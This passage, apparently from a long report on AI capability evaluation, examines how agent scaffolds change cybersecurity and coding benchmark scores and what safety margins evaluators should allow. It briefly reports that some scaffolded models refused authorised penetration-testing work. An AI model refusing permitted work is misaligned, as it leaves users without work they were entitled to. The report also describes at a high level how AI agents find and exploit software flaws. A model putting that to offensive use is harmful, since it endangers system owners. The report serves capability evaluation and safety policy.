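ARTEMIS outscored half of the professionals, while Codex outscored two and CyAgent none. This is some of the best field evidence for a specialised scaffold, but ARTEMIS ran for about thirty times as long as Codex, which collected nearly three-quarters as many points before reporting that it was finished. Nobody restarted Codex or gave it another part of the network to search. More runs might have found the same flaws again, but on a network of 8,000 machines they could easily have found others.

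Much of what kept ARTEMIS working, including its task lists, notes and summaries, would help an agent on any long job, not just in security. Its tailored instructions and checking module are closer to specialisation. Lin and colleagues did not test the parts separately.

The scoring also affects the size of the lead. ARTEMIS beat Codex by 14.6 points, of which 11.6 came from technical complexity and only 3 from severity. Lin and colleagues rewarded complex attacks more than penetration testers usually do because they wanted to measure skill. For an organisation that mainly cares about the damage an attacker could do, there was little difference between the two agents.

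Three other scaffolds scored zero. Incalmo with GPT-5, which follows a rigid task plan, stalled during its early exploration of the network. MAPTA with GPT-5 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 refused the work, though ARTEMIS used the same models without a refusal. The refusals are not evidence of how skilled the models are, but they matter for what a user could achieve, since the user can choose a scaffold in which the model cooperates.

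In the study's headline result, a version of ARTEMIS with several different models as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents scored a total of 95.2, beating nine of the ten professionals. This result has no same-model comparison. CyAgent scored 23.6 with Claude Sonnet 4 alone, so the difference includes the effects of the stronger supervisors and longer running time as well as the scaffold.

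ARTEMIS had almost no advantage over CyAgent on Cybench's puzzles. GPT-5 solved 48.6 per cent in ARTEMIS and 45.9 per cent in CyAgent, probably a difference of one puzzle, which Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They had expected little benefit because ARTEMIS improves planning over a long engagement and adds no knowledge of security. Comparing the two scaffolds only on puzzles would have missed a possible difference on longer work.

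Even ARTEMIS didn't bring out everything GPT-5 could do. When Lin and colleagues gave it hints of varying detail about four flaws it had missed, it found each at least once, so its main difficulty was noticing where to look rather than carrying out the attack. It also struggled with graphical interfaces. Most of the professionals took control of a Windows machine through a web page that ARTEMIS could not operate properly. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers refused to load its page.

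Each agent had one scored run in each configuration, too few for a statistical test. The university's IT staff knew about the study and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. Lin and colleagues were also testing their own scaffold, and OpenAI had given the project an unrestricted gift.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Nobody knows how many flaws the university network contained. DARPA, the US defence research agency, avoided that problem in its AI Cyber Challenge by planting 63 flaws in real open-source projects. The organisers wrote most of them by hand so that models could not have memorised the answers. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems found and repaired flaws for about 143 hours without human help.

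DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted, a figure that later analysis raised to 25. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the teams' total spending at $359,000, with $82,000 going on language models and most of the total on ordinary computing.

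Much of that computing went to fuzzing, a long-established technique that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it crash. All seven teams used it. The challenge therefore tested large systems in which language models were one component. DARPA did not enter a general agent for comparison.

In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), several of whom had belonged to finalist teams, later filled part of this gap. They found that standard fuzzing alone could catch 34 of the 63 flaws when they pointed it at the right parts of each program. The finalists found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, mainly because their language models could work out what input a program expected, such as a valid PDF or spreadsheet. A general coding agent might have done the same, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one on finding flaws.

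The repair tests ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in two scaffolds, with three runs per flaw, and gave it an input that triggered each flaw. One scaffold was Claude Code, and the other was MultiRetrieval, a simple agent with code search and prompts designed for security repairs.

| Result on 63 flaws | Claude Code | MultiRetrieval |
|---|---|---|
| At least one patch passed the automatic checks | 53 | 57 |
| At least one patch was correct after human review | 33 | 31 |
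| Total model cost | $120 | $222 |

This comes close to a controlled test of specialisation, and the general agent did as well as the specialised one at about half the cost. A difference of two flaws is too small to show that Claude Code was better. MultiRetrieval is deliberately basic, so a more elaborate security agent might have beaten both.

The automatic checks alone would have put the specialised agent slightly ahead, but human reviewers did not confirm that gain. The checks included rebuilding the program, repeating the attack and running functional tests, yet well over a third of the apparent repairs were wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did.

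The finalists repaired 16 flaws that neither agent could, and missed nine that at least one of the agents repaired. These counts do not measure the value of the finalists' designs, because the 16 are the combined work of seven teams that did not all use the same models. The two agents also started with an input that triggered the flaw, while the finalists usually had to find one first.

Reliability also had a large effect on the final ranking. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, and Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. The systems in second and third place both stopped working partway through. Most of another team's patches did not count because of a bug in its submission software. Zhang and colleagues estimate that reliably applying the basic techniques alone would have been enough to finish in the top three.

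Team Atlanta's winning system combined eight agents for writing repairs, including the general coding agents Aider and SWE-agent as well as the team's own designs. The team spent 59 per cent of its model credits, a larger share than any other team, while most of its rivals spent less than a quarter. Its victory shows that a well-funded specialist team can build a strong system, but it does not show how much specialisation contributed.

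### Google's Big Sleep

In October 2024, Big Sleep, the successor to Google's Naptime agent, found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The developers fixed it before it reached an official release. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software.

The team narrowed the search by giving the agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a recent change to SQLite's code and asking it to look for related problems that the change had not fixed. Human researchers often work this way, because one flaw tends to have others like it nearby. The agent's first test failed because it needed a component missing from this copy of SQLite. The agent looked for a substitute and, while using it, found a slightly different flaw from the one it was looking for.

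Project Zero then spent 150 CPU-hours trying to find the same flaw by fuzzing, without success. That makes the discovery more impressive, but SQLite's usual fuzzing set-ups had missed the flaw partly because they left out the affected feature or contained an older version of it. The team thought a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

The result shows that Gemini 1.5 Pro could find a real flaw with this scaffold and starting point, but it doesn't show whether the model needed the scaffold. Project Zero could have tested this by pasting the code change into a general agent's prompt and asking for related flaws, but didn't. It also didn't report how many other code changes Big Sleep had examined without success.

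Later successes also relied on help from people. According to Google's *A summer of security*, Big Sleep found another serious SQLite flaw, known until then only to attackers, by following leads from the company's threat-intelligence staff. Techzine reports that these staff had seen signs that someone was preparing an attack but could not identify the flaw it would exploit.

### Claude Mythos Preview in a simple scaffold

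In April 2026, Anthropic reported much larger results from a much simpler set-up. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes using a new model to search for unknown flaws. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, started Claude Code and gave it a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The model decided what to read, what to run and when to use a debugger.

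They added three things to this basic agent. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of the agent then started from different files, beginning with the highest-rated. Finally, another copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

With this scaffold, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, an extensively fuzzed video-processing library. Carlini and colleagues say they have identified thousands of other serious flaws.

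The set-up was simple, but the search of OpenBSD took about 1,000 runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The $20,000 also paid for several dozen other findings.

Most of the improvement over Anthropic's earlier models seems to have come from the model rather than the scaffold. When Carlini and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 turn known Firefox flaws into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times, although the test left out some of the browser's usual defences. Switching from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview would have brought a bigger gain than almost any specialised scaffold in this report.

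Specialised scaffolds may still matter. Like XBOW, Anthropic did not run its new model in both a simple and a specialised scaffold on the same targets, and a security company might find considerably more with Mythos Preview and its own tools. Claude Code is also a product harness that Anthropic develops alongside its models, and rating files for security risk is a small piece of specialisation. Still, the account shows that an outsider with a strong enough model needs very little specialised engineering to find serious flaws.

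Outsiders could check only a small part of this when it appeared. More than 99 per cent of the flaws had not yet been fixed, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details and published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, so that they can later prove they had those reports at the time. Security contractors reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of them. That supports the model's judgement on those reports, but the estimate of thousands of serious flaws depends on the rest being similar.

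In XBOW's response, Ford says that the company tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and that GPT-5.5 finds vulnerabilities about as well and more efficiently. He doesn't give Mythos Preview's score, and he made the claim while announcing that GPT-5.5 was now part of XBOW's product. The blogger Crosley notes in *Project Glasswing* that by September 2026 Anthropic itself had reported an open-weight model with almost the same success rate as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits. The open-weight model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither reply compares scaffolds, but both suggest that Mythos Preview's results did not depend on something unique to that model and Claude Code.

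### What real targets add and leave out

Even without a baseline, a field report can show that something is possible. If an agent breaks into a real server, that is direct evidence of what a determined user could achieve. Finding a previously unknown flaw is particularly good evidence because the model cannot have memorised it.

Real targets also test skills that benchmarks often leave out. On the university network, an agent had to choose among thousands of machines, keep track of what it had tried and decide when a lead was worth pursuing, without knowing in advance that a particular machine had a flaw. The builders also put in more work than an evaluator usually can for one test, so their results are a better guide to what a serious outside team could do.

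The baseline is essential for crediting a result to the scaffold. Among the comparisons in this section, only Lin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues ran the same model in both a specialised and a general agent. The specialised agent did better in one comparison but ran for far longer, and the two agents performed about equally in the other.

The total number of flaws in a live target is rarely known, so a count of findings doesn't show how many an agent missed. Comparing two agents' findings can give a rough estimate of the total. Suppose one agent finds 40 flaws and another finds 30, including 15 that the first also found. The second agent has found 15 of the first agent's 40, or 37.5 per cent. If that is also its success rate on all the flaws, there are about 30 / 0.375 = 80 in total, and the two agents together have missed 25. The true total is probably higher, because both agents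 tend to find the obvious flaws, which increases the overlap.

XBOW reports that, in a single run, its agent with GPT-5 found 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities that the previous version had found, while the previous version had found 23 per cent of those that GPT-5 found. GPT-5 probably finds less than 70 per cent of all vulnerabilities in one run. Even the better version missed a good deal, and XBOW says that it normally examines a customer's system several times.

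XBOW gave both versions of its agent the same time on live targets but did not report what each cost to run, so the two may have had different budgets. A system with many agents working in parallel can also do far more in an hour than a single agent.

Unreported failures are harder to correct for. A company has little reason to publish a search that found nothing, and a discovery in one famous program may follow fruitless searches of many others. Anthropic's figures for OpenBSD are useful because they include the cost of unsuccessful runs. Without such figures, readers can't tell whether an agent finds a serious flaw in one run in ten or one in ten thousand.

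A fair field trial would not be hard to design. One team would adapt a specialised scaffold to a set of real programs, and another would spend as much effort on a good general agent. Both would use the same model and budget, and would restart any agent that stopped early. Reviewers would judge the reports without knowing which agent wrote them, and the organisers would publish every run. XBOW could run a smaller version now by testing GPT-5 in Codex on its internal benchmark.

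## Whether evaluators can anticipate what outsiders will build

Evaluators usually test a model before its release, while outside teams can keep improving their scaffolds for as long as the model is available. To judge how long a score will stand, evaluators have to predict what those teams will build. Evaluators can be fairly confident that someone will build a better scaffold, but it is much harder to predict how much it will raise the score. They can often guess the general techniques it will use, but rarely its particular design.

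### How quickly outsiders overtake a score

People build new scaffolds quickly once a benchmark attracts attention. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) collected results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The benchmark launched in October 2025 with results for 50 agents, each a pairing of a model and a scaffold. Over the next three and a half months, people added 51 more, using 17 kinds of scaffold not in the original batch. With so many attempts, some were probably improvements, though not all.

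The table lists six cases in which a system built outside an evaluation team beat the evaluators' own set-up. One independent researcher built the ARC-AGI-2 system, which is described in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026).

| Test | Evaluators' score | Outside build's score | Gain | Kind of build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval 2 buffer overflows, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.05 (April 2024) | 0.71 in one attempt, Naptime (June 2024) | 0.66 | specialist |
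| InterCode puzzles | 40%, GPT-4 (2023) | 95%, Palisade (late 2024) | 55 points, partly from newer models and a smaller set of puzzles | general |
| Hacking, GPT-5 | about level with o3 (August 2025) | 79% on different tasks, XBOW (eight days later) | unknown | specialist |
| CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% (late November 2025) | 77.8%, Claude Code (about a week later) | 35.6 points | general |
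| ARC-AGI-2 | 54.2%, GPT-5.2 Pro (listed by February 2026) | 72.9%, Land (submitted December 2025) | 18.7 points, with several models | specialist |
| ARC-AGI-3 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% (reported July 2026) | 38.3%, OpenAI's harness (July 2026) | 25.0 points | general |

The results from Naptime, XBOW and Claude Code all came within about two months of the scores they beat or were claimed to beat. Half of the builds were general-purpose, so an evaluator who watched only for specialist systems would have missed the gain on CORE-Bench, one of the largest with a single model.

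The table lists only successes. Outside it, METR found no significant improvement when it replaced its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, and OpenAI's specialised security product found fewer flaws than ordinary Codex. Nobody keeps a list of builders who tried to beat an evaluator's score and failed, so the table shows that outsiders can overtake a score within days but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

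### A forecast that can now be graded

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made separate predictions for their own simple scaffold ("low elicitation") and for the best public systems ("high elicitation"). They ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold, which had a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of the tasks, while the best public scaffold known to use that model had solved 62.2 per cent. Pimpale and colleagues attribute such gaps to extra computation, more tools and knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating a bug and writing tests.

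Each forecast starts from a model's release date. A straight line converts the date into a rating R on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. An S-shaped curve then converts the rating into a benchmark score:

R = c × date + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(aR + b))

The letters a to d are constants estimated from past results. Pimpale and colleagues used only runs in their own scaffold for low elicitation. They added public leaderboard results for high elicitation, so that curve mixes many scaffolds.

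The forecasters had first tried the method on older benchmarks that don't involve agents, where its typical error for leading models was about 9.5 percentage points. Some of those trials covered only two months, so they were a weak test of a forecast covering the eleven months from February 2025 to January 2026.

Several sources now make it possible to check the result. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists the scores from a new run of leading models in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 4.5, available since November, came first with 76.8 per cent. On the day of Willison's post, Sonar (2026), which sells code-review software, announced that its agent had taken first place on the full leaderboard with 79.2 per cent. Anthropic had claimed 80.9 per cent for Opus 4.5 in its own tests, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5* (Kanchwala, 2025).

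| | Forecast for January 2026 | Result in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold | 54% | 76.8% |
| Best system | 87% | 79.2% to 80.9% |
| Gap | 33 points | 2 to 4 points |

The forecast was 6 to 8 points too high for the best system, a reasonable error over that period, but 23 points too low for simple scaffolds. The SWE-bench team had already reported 65 per cent with mini-SWE-agent in July 2025, five months after the forecast appeared. The gap between the two kinds of scaffold, which matters most for anticipating outsiders, was about a tenth of what Pimpale and colleagues had projected.

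This is not just because high scores leave less room for improvement. In 2024, replacing the simple scaffold with the best one multiplied Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds of success by 3.3. The forecast implied a factor of 5.7 by January 2026, but the actual factor was between 1.15 and 1.3.

Pimpale and colleagues also predicted when SWE-bench scores would reach 90 per cent. They expected simple scaffolds to get there in January 2028, but Vals AI's SWE-bench page lists Claude Opus 5 in mini-SWE-agent at 97.0 per cent on 1 September 2026, at least 16 months early. They expected the best systems to get there around March 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The highest self-reported developer score listed on the site There's An AI For That up to May 2026 is 87.6 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.7 in April. If the list is complete, the best systems passed 90 per cent a few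 months later than predicted, but well inside the interval.

The error on simple scaffolds has several plausible explanations. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignored reasoning models, which are trained to use much more computation before they answer. Absorption, memorised solutions and extra training on bug repair may also have raised the scores.

The simple scaffold may have been unusually weak. It stopped after 50 messages, and it deleted the oldest messages if the model ran out of context. What counts as "low elicitation" therefore depends on how carefully the simple scaffold was built. According to Epoch AI's SWE-bench page, the scores of the models it retested rose significantly when it upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026, although the new scaffold was still a simple loop. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mini-SWE-agent would show how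 much of the original 29-point gap a better simple scaffold could have closed.

The gap remains in some places. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, a page that collects published results, lists Opus 4.5 at 77.8 to 79.0 per cent in three general scaffolds in February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a less capable model, ranged from 68.4 to 76.0 per cent in the same three.

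Larger differences between scaffolds remained on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares Terminus 2, a plain command-line scaffold, with Codex. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5 per cent in Terminus 2 and 54.7 per cent in Codex, while the smallest version of the model scored 37.4 per cent in Terminus 2 and 52.1 per cent in Codex. With GPT-5, the difference was 25 per cent. A forecaster who concluded from SWE-bench Verified that the gap had closed on coding tasks in general would have been wrong.

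A developer doesn't always get the highest score from its own model. The Center for AI Safety got 56.7 per cent from Claude Opus 4.6 in the plain scaffold, while Anthropic had reported 53.4 per cent.

Past gaps are also a poor guide because they partly depend on how hard outsiders have tried. On Cybench's security puzzles, Pimpale and colleagues projected scores of 55 per cent with low elicitation and 66 per cent with high elicitation. They thought this gap was smaller than the one on SWE-bench Verified because people had put far less effort into Cybench. An evaluator who used this 11-point gap as a margin would have underestimated what a serious attempt could add.

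### Why rankings are easier to predict

Ndzomga's study suggests that evaluators can predict agents' rankings better than their scores. It used results from Terminal-Bench and seven of HAL's benchmarks, covering 33 scaffolds. For each benchmark, Ndzomga selected a small set of tasks and used agents' results on these to predict their scores on the whole benchmark. In one test, Ndzomga left out every agent that used a particular scaffold when choosing the tasks and fitting the predictions, then predicted those agents' scores.

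The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.92 with the best way of choosing tasks for each benchmark, and the predictions put about 90 per cent of pairs of agents in the right order. Predicted scores were less accurate. They explained 65 per cent of the variation between agents, compared with 90 per cent when Ndzomga left out only one agent at a time and the data usually included others with the same scaffold. For one web-browsing benchmark, the predicted scores were worse than guessing the average, but the rankings were very accurate.

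A new scaffold can raise most agents' scores by a similar amount without changing their order. Suppose two models score 40 and 30 per cent in an evaluator's harness, and a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that reaches 50. If a new scaffold adds 15 points to both, the ranking stays the same, but the first model crosses the threshold. Stable rankings are therefore much more useful for choosing a model than for deciding whether one is safe to release.

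Ndzomga's predictions also require results from the new agent on some of the tasks. They can save money when an evaluator tests an existing agent, but they can't forecast the score of one that nobody has built. The evidence on unfamiliar scaffolds is limited for HAL's benchmarks, which have only two scaffolds each.

### What the ARC-AGI-2 system looked like

Land's system shows how much of an outsider's scaffold an evaluator might foresee. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle gives a few examples of coloured grids before and after a transformation. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two guesses.

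The system collects up to 29 candidate answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some runs receive the grids as text, some receive them as pictures, and others write programs that carry out the transformation. Three runs of GPT-5.2 then act as judges. Each reads the reasoning behind all the candidates and picks two answers, which may include a new one that combines parts of several candidates. The two grids with the most support become the system's guesses. If the early candidates agree strongly, the system skips the remaining ones to save money.

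Land wanted judges that could choose a minority answer, because on the hardest puzzles most candidate answers tend to contain the same mistake. On the public puzzles, the judges solved seven more of the 167 test grids than a majority vote would have, a gain of about 4 percentage points. Most of the system's lead over a single model therefore probably came from the number and variety of its candidates.

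The system also cost far more to run. On ARC Prize's hidden puzzles, it scored 72.9 per cent at $38.99 per puzzle, while GPT-5.2 alone, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 52.9 per cent at $1.90. Land attributes some of the cost to failed requests and repeated attempts, but even the cheaper run on public puzzles cost $19.69 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 might have closed part of the 20-point gap with a budget 10 or 20 times larger, so the gap doesn't measure the gain from specialisation at equal cost. However, privacy settings in the official test prevented the code-writing runs from testing and revising their programs, which may have lowered the system's score.

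An evaluator could have foreseen the general plan of sampling many answers, presenting the problem in different ways and using a model to choose, but the details would have been harder to guess. Land found that slightly distorted pictures worked better than exact ones, possibly because exact pictures led the models to reason cell by cell. Detailed instructions about how to think made the candidates more alike and lowered the score. Repeatedly refining an answer had the same effect, although it would be a natural choice for a designer. Land discovered this over several months of trial and error.

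Code repair also shows that the best builds can change form. In 2024, fixed workflows such as Agentless beat many general agents. Sonar's agent came from the team behind AutoCodeRover, one of the specialised systems of that period. According to Plushcap, a site that summarises technology companies' blog posts, the team replaced a constrained two-stage workflow with a single agent that works more freely, because newer models could handle the task that way. An evaluator in 2024 could reasonably have expected more elaborate workflows to follow, and building a better fixed workflow would not have prepared them for this change.

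### Whether outside builds preview the next model

ARC Prize announced Land's result on 3 February 2026. Days later, Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reported that an upgraded version of Deep Think had reached 84.6 per cent on the same benchmark, a score ARC Prize had verified. Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini spends more computation before it answers. Its earlier preview had scored 45.1 per cent, well below Land's system.

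Results on SWE-bench Verified followed a similar course. An outside team had reached 62.2 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the end of 2024, and by July 2025 mini-SWE-agent, a plain agent, could reach 65 per cent with newer models. In both cases, an elaborate scaffold reached a level of performance months before a vendor's product or a plain agent did. If this happens regularly, evaluators could use results from outside scaffolds as an early indication of what the next model will do without one.

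Two cases are not enough to establish a pattern, and both have a simpler explanation. When models are improving quickly, a new one will soon beat almost any earlier score, whether or not the earlier build revealed anything about it. Developers also pay close attention to popular benchmarks, so later models may improve more on those than on the tasks an evaluator cares about.

A stronger test would compare results on individual puzzles. Land has published the complete records of the run on public puzzles. If outside builds show what the next model will be able to do, Land's system should already have solved most of the puzzles that a new model solves for the first time. The comparison would have to account for difficulty, since any two systems are likely to solve the easier puzzles first.

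Even a reliable preview might give little warning. Land submitted the system on 15 December, but the official result appeared seven weeks later, and Google's announcement followed almost immediately. An evaluator who waited for verified results would have had only a few days' warning.

### Preparing for better builds

Evaluators can reduce the chance of a surprise by working harder on their own scaffolds. Starace reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original study of time horizons, and less on the others. METR's general scaffolds later did about as well as Claude Code and Codex, but METR did not test specialised builds. A few weeks of tuning may therefore match a leading product but still fall short of what a team could build by working on one kind of task for months.

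Uneven tuning also distorts forecasts. If an evaluator spends three weeks on the newest model and three days on the older ones, some of the apparent progress will be due to the extra work. Starace points out that predictions based on these scores will contain the same error.

The team that runs mini-SWE-agent for the SWE-bench leaderboard makes general fixes but does not tune it to raise scores, because it wants a fair comparison between models. That policy is sensible for ranking models, but a safety team that relied on the same scores would need to do the extra elicitation itself.

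Evaluators can also pay outsiders to build better agents. Palisade Research tried this in 2025 by opening two capture-the-flag competitions to teams of AI agents, with prizes totalling $7,500. The best AI teams finished in the top 5 per cent of entrants at one event and the top 10 per cent at the other. Palisade proposed such bounties as a cheap way to track AI capabilities. The competitions showed that small prizes can attract capable builders, but they mainly compared the agents with human teams, so we can't tell how much the prizes added to what Palisade could have achieved itself.

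Open leaderboards can serve a similar purpose without a prize for each result. An outside researcher submitted a better CORE-Bench run to HAL, which showed that the leaderboard's scores were too low, and ARC Prize tested Land's system on puzzles Land had never seen. Hidden tasks are especially useful because an outside team has usually tuned its build on the public ones. Land had done so, but the score fell only from 76.1 per cent on the public puzzles to 72.9 per cent on the hidden ones.

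Testing every submission in full can be expensive. Ndzomga found that evaluators could still rank agents accurately using only the tasks that 30 to 70 per cent of earlier agents had solved, which cut the number of tasks by 44 to 70 per cent on most benchmarks. An evaluator could use this shorter test to check whether a new build is better than its own agent, then run the full benchmark to measure the difference. Ndzomga warns against using the shorter test for claims about absolute capability.

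Bounties and leaderboards miss builders who don't want to share their work. A criminal group has no reason to submit its best agent, and a security company may prefer to keep its methods secret. Public entries therefore show only the minimum that outsiders can do.

Evaluators could also have software search for better scaffolds. Guo and colleagues describe a shift towards treating the scaffold as something that a program can edit, test and improve. Nobody would then have to guess the best design in advance, because a search could try hundreds of combinations of prompts, tools and checks, including ones that a human engineer would reject.

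The results so far are promising but modest. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes an agent that writes its own tools while working on a problem. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the agent scored 8.3 percentage points higher than the best of three earlier agents that had improved themselves in advance, but the difference is only five tasks, so luck could explain much of it. On SWE-bench Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored 45.8 per cent, against 43.6 per cent for SWE-agent, which uses hand-designed tools. This suggests that an automatic method can at least match a good manual design.

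Using separate tasks for the final test matters even more in automated search than in manual tuning, because a program that tries 500 scaffolds on 50 tasks will almost certainly find one that does well by luck. The evaluator also needs to check that the search has not written the answers into the scaffold. The most useful experiment would be to give a search program an older model and the tasks from a case such as CORE-Bench, then see whether it finds a scaffold as good as the one outsiders later built. Until someone does this on several benchmarks, automated search can reasonably add to human effort but not replace it.

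### What the EU's code of practice requires

European rules already call for developers to consider what outsiders could do. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

The code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation when they evaluate these risks, with methods such as scaffolding, tools, prompting, fine-tuning and test-time compute. Signatories must at least match the elicitation that realistic misuse actors could manage. They must also match the way people will probably use the model, for example by giving it equivalent scaffolding and tools.

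A developer could not satisfy this standard by running a plain ReAct loop if likely attackers would use a much better agent. For cyber risks, it would probably have to test a leading general product and at least one specialised system. Someone still has to judge which attackers are realistic and what they could build, so a developer that underestimates outsiders could believe in good faith that it had matched them.

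The code partly allows for this. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. The code does not specify how large the margin should be.

### How large a margin to allow

Tom Davidson and colleagues made an early case for such a margin in 2023. They surveyed methods that improve a model after its main training, including better prompts, tools and scaffolds, and estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement. Most gave the same improvement as increasing training computation more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. They suggested that developers leave a margin for later improvements when judging whether a model is dangerous, since these methods are cheap and outsiders keep inventing new ones.

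On a benchmark, a margin works as follows. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model could reach a score T. The evaluator measures a score s, adds a margin m, and recommends the safeguards if

s + m ≥ T

With a threshold of 60 per cent and a margin of 20 points, the developer would act on any measured score of 40 per cent or more. The margin is wide enough if nothing outsiders build adds more than 20 points to the score while people are using the model.

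A 20-point margin would cover three of four gains from earlier examples. A compulsory test added 2.4 points to mini-SWE-agent's score with DeepSeek. Changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, if Epoch AI's percentages refer to points. The margin would not cover the 35.6 points that Claude Code added on CORE-Bench.

Four outside builds are far too few to show that a 20-point margin works 75 per cent of the time, even if they were a random sample. In that case, the 95 per cent interval for the true share would run from about 19 to 99 per cent, and there would be a one-in-five chance that the next gain was larger than any of the four.

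The examples are also not a random sample, since builders rarely publish small gains or failures. Suppose 100 teams try to beat an evaluator's score. Ninety gain less than 5 points and publish nothing, while ten gain more than 20 and announce it. If the evaluator had allowed a 20-point margin for such gains, every published result would exceed it, although it covered 90 per cent of the attempts. But if the evaluator wants to know what the most successful team could do, the margin has failed, because one build that exceeds it is enough. The most successful team may also keep its build secret, so the largest gain may never become public.

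To choose a margin properly, evaluators would need to record their scores in advance, follow every serious attempt to beat them for a fixed period, and note the largest gain for each model and kind of task. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast is useful partly because it was specific enough for results to prove it wrong. Fifty such predictions would be a much better basis for a margin than a list of famous surprises.

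A margin of a fixed number of points is also crude. A model that already scores 90 per cent cannot gain 20 points, and one that scores 5 per cent would have to solve five times as many tasks to do so. A margin based on odds never takes a score above 100 per cent. If the evaluator assumes that a better scaffold could triple the odds of success, a score of 5 per cent becomes about 14, 30 becomes 56 and 90 becomes 96. But Claude Code multiplied the odds on CORE-Bench by 4.8, so the evaluator still has to decide how rare a gain to allow for.

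Many people would object that a margin wide enough for rare, large gains makes an evaluation useless. Covering all four examples would take a margin of about 36 points, so with a threshold of 60 per cent, the developer would have to act on any score of 24 per cent or more. If most new models score above that, the developer will have to add safeguards to nearly all of them, including many that no outsider could bring close to the threshold. It could save money by skipping the test and assuming that every model is dangerous. It might also start to ignore the results.

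This is a good argument against using one wide margin for every test, but a weaker one against a margin that depends on how much work went into the score. Several of the largest gains in the table of overtaken scores came from baselines with serious limitations. Meta's security test allowed GPT-4 Turbo a single reply without tools, and the official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier reasoning. HAL could have measured Claude Code's 35.6 points itself by running a product already on sale. An evaluator who has tried the leading products, a specialised build and several attempts per task can justify a smaller margin than one who has run a single plain loop. This also gives developers a reason to fund better elicitation, because a smaller margin makes it easier to show that a model is safe.

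Evaluators can't always tell beforehand that a baseline is weak. HAL's team knew CORE-Bench very well and still did not realise how much its scaffold was limiting Opus 4.5's score. For a high-stakes decision, it would therefore be sensible to reduce the margin only after an independent team has tried for a fixed time to beat the score and failed.

The response can also depend on how close the score is to the threshold. If a model crosses the threshold only with the margin added, the developer might spend another month on elicitation or offer a bounty, but if the measured score crosses it, the model would need the safeguards immediately. A false alarm would then lead to some extra testing instead of a delayed release, so the developer could use a wider margin.

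Finally, the margin has to last only until the developer can test again and act on the result. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for better scaffolds, repeat the evaluation every few months and restrict access if necessary. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back, so its margin has to allow for anything outsiders might later build with the model.
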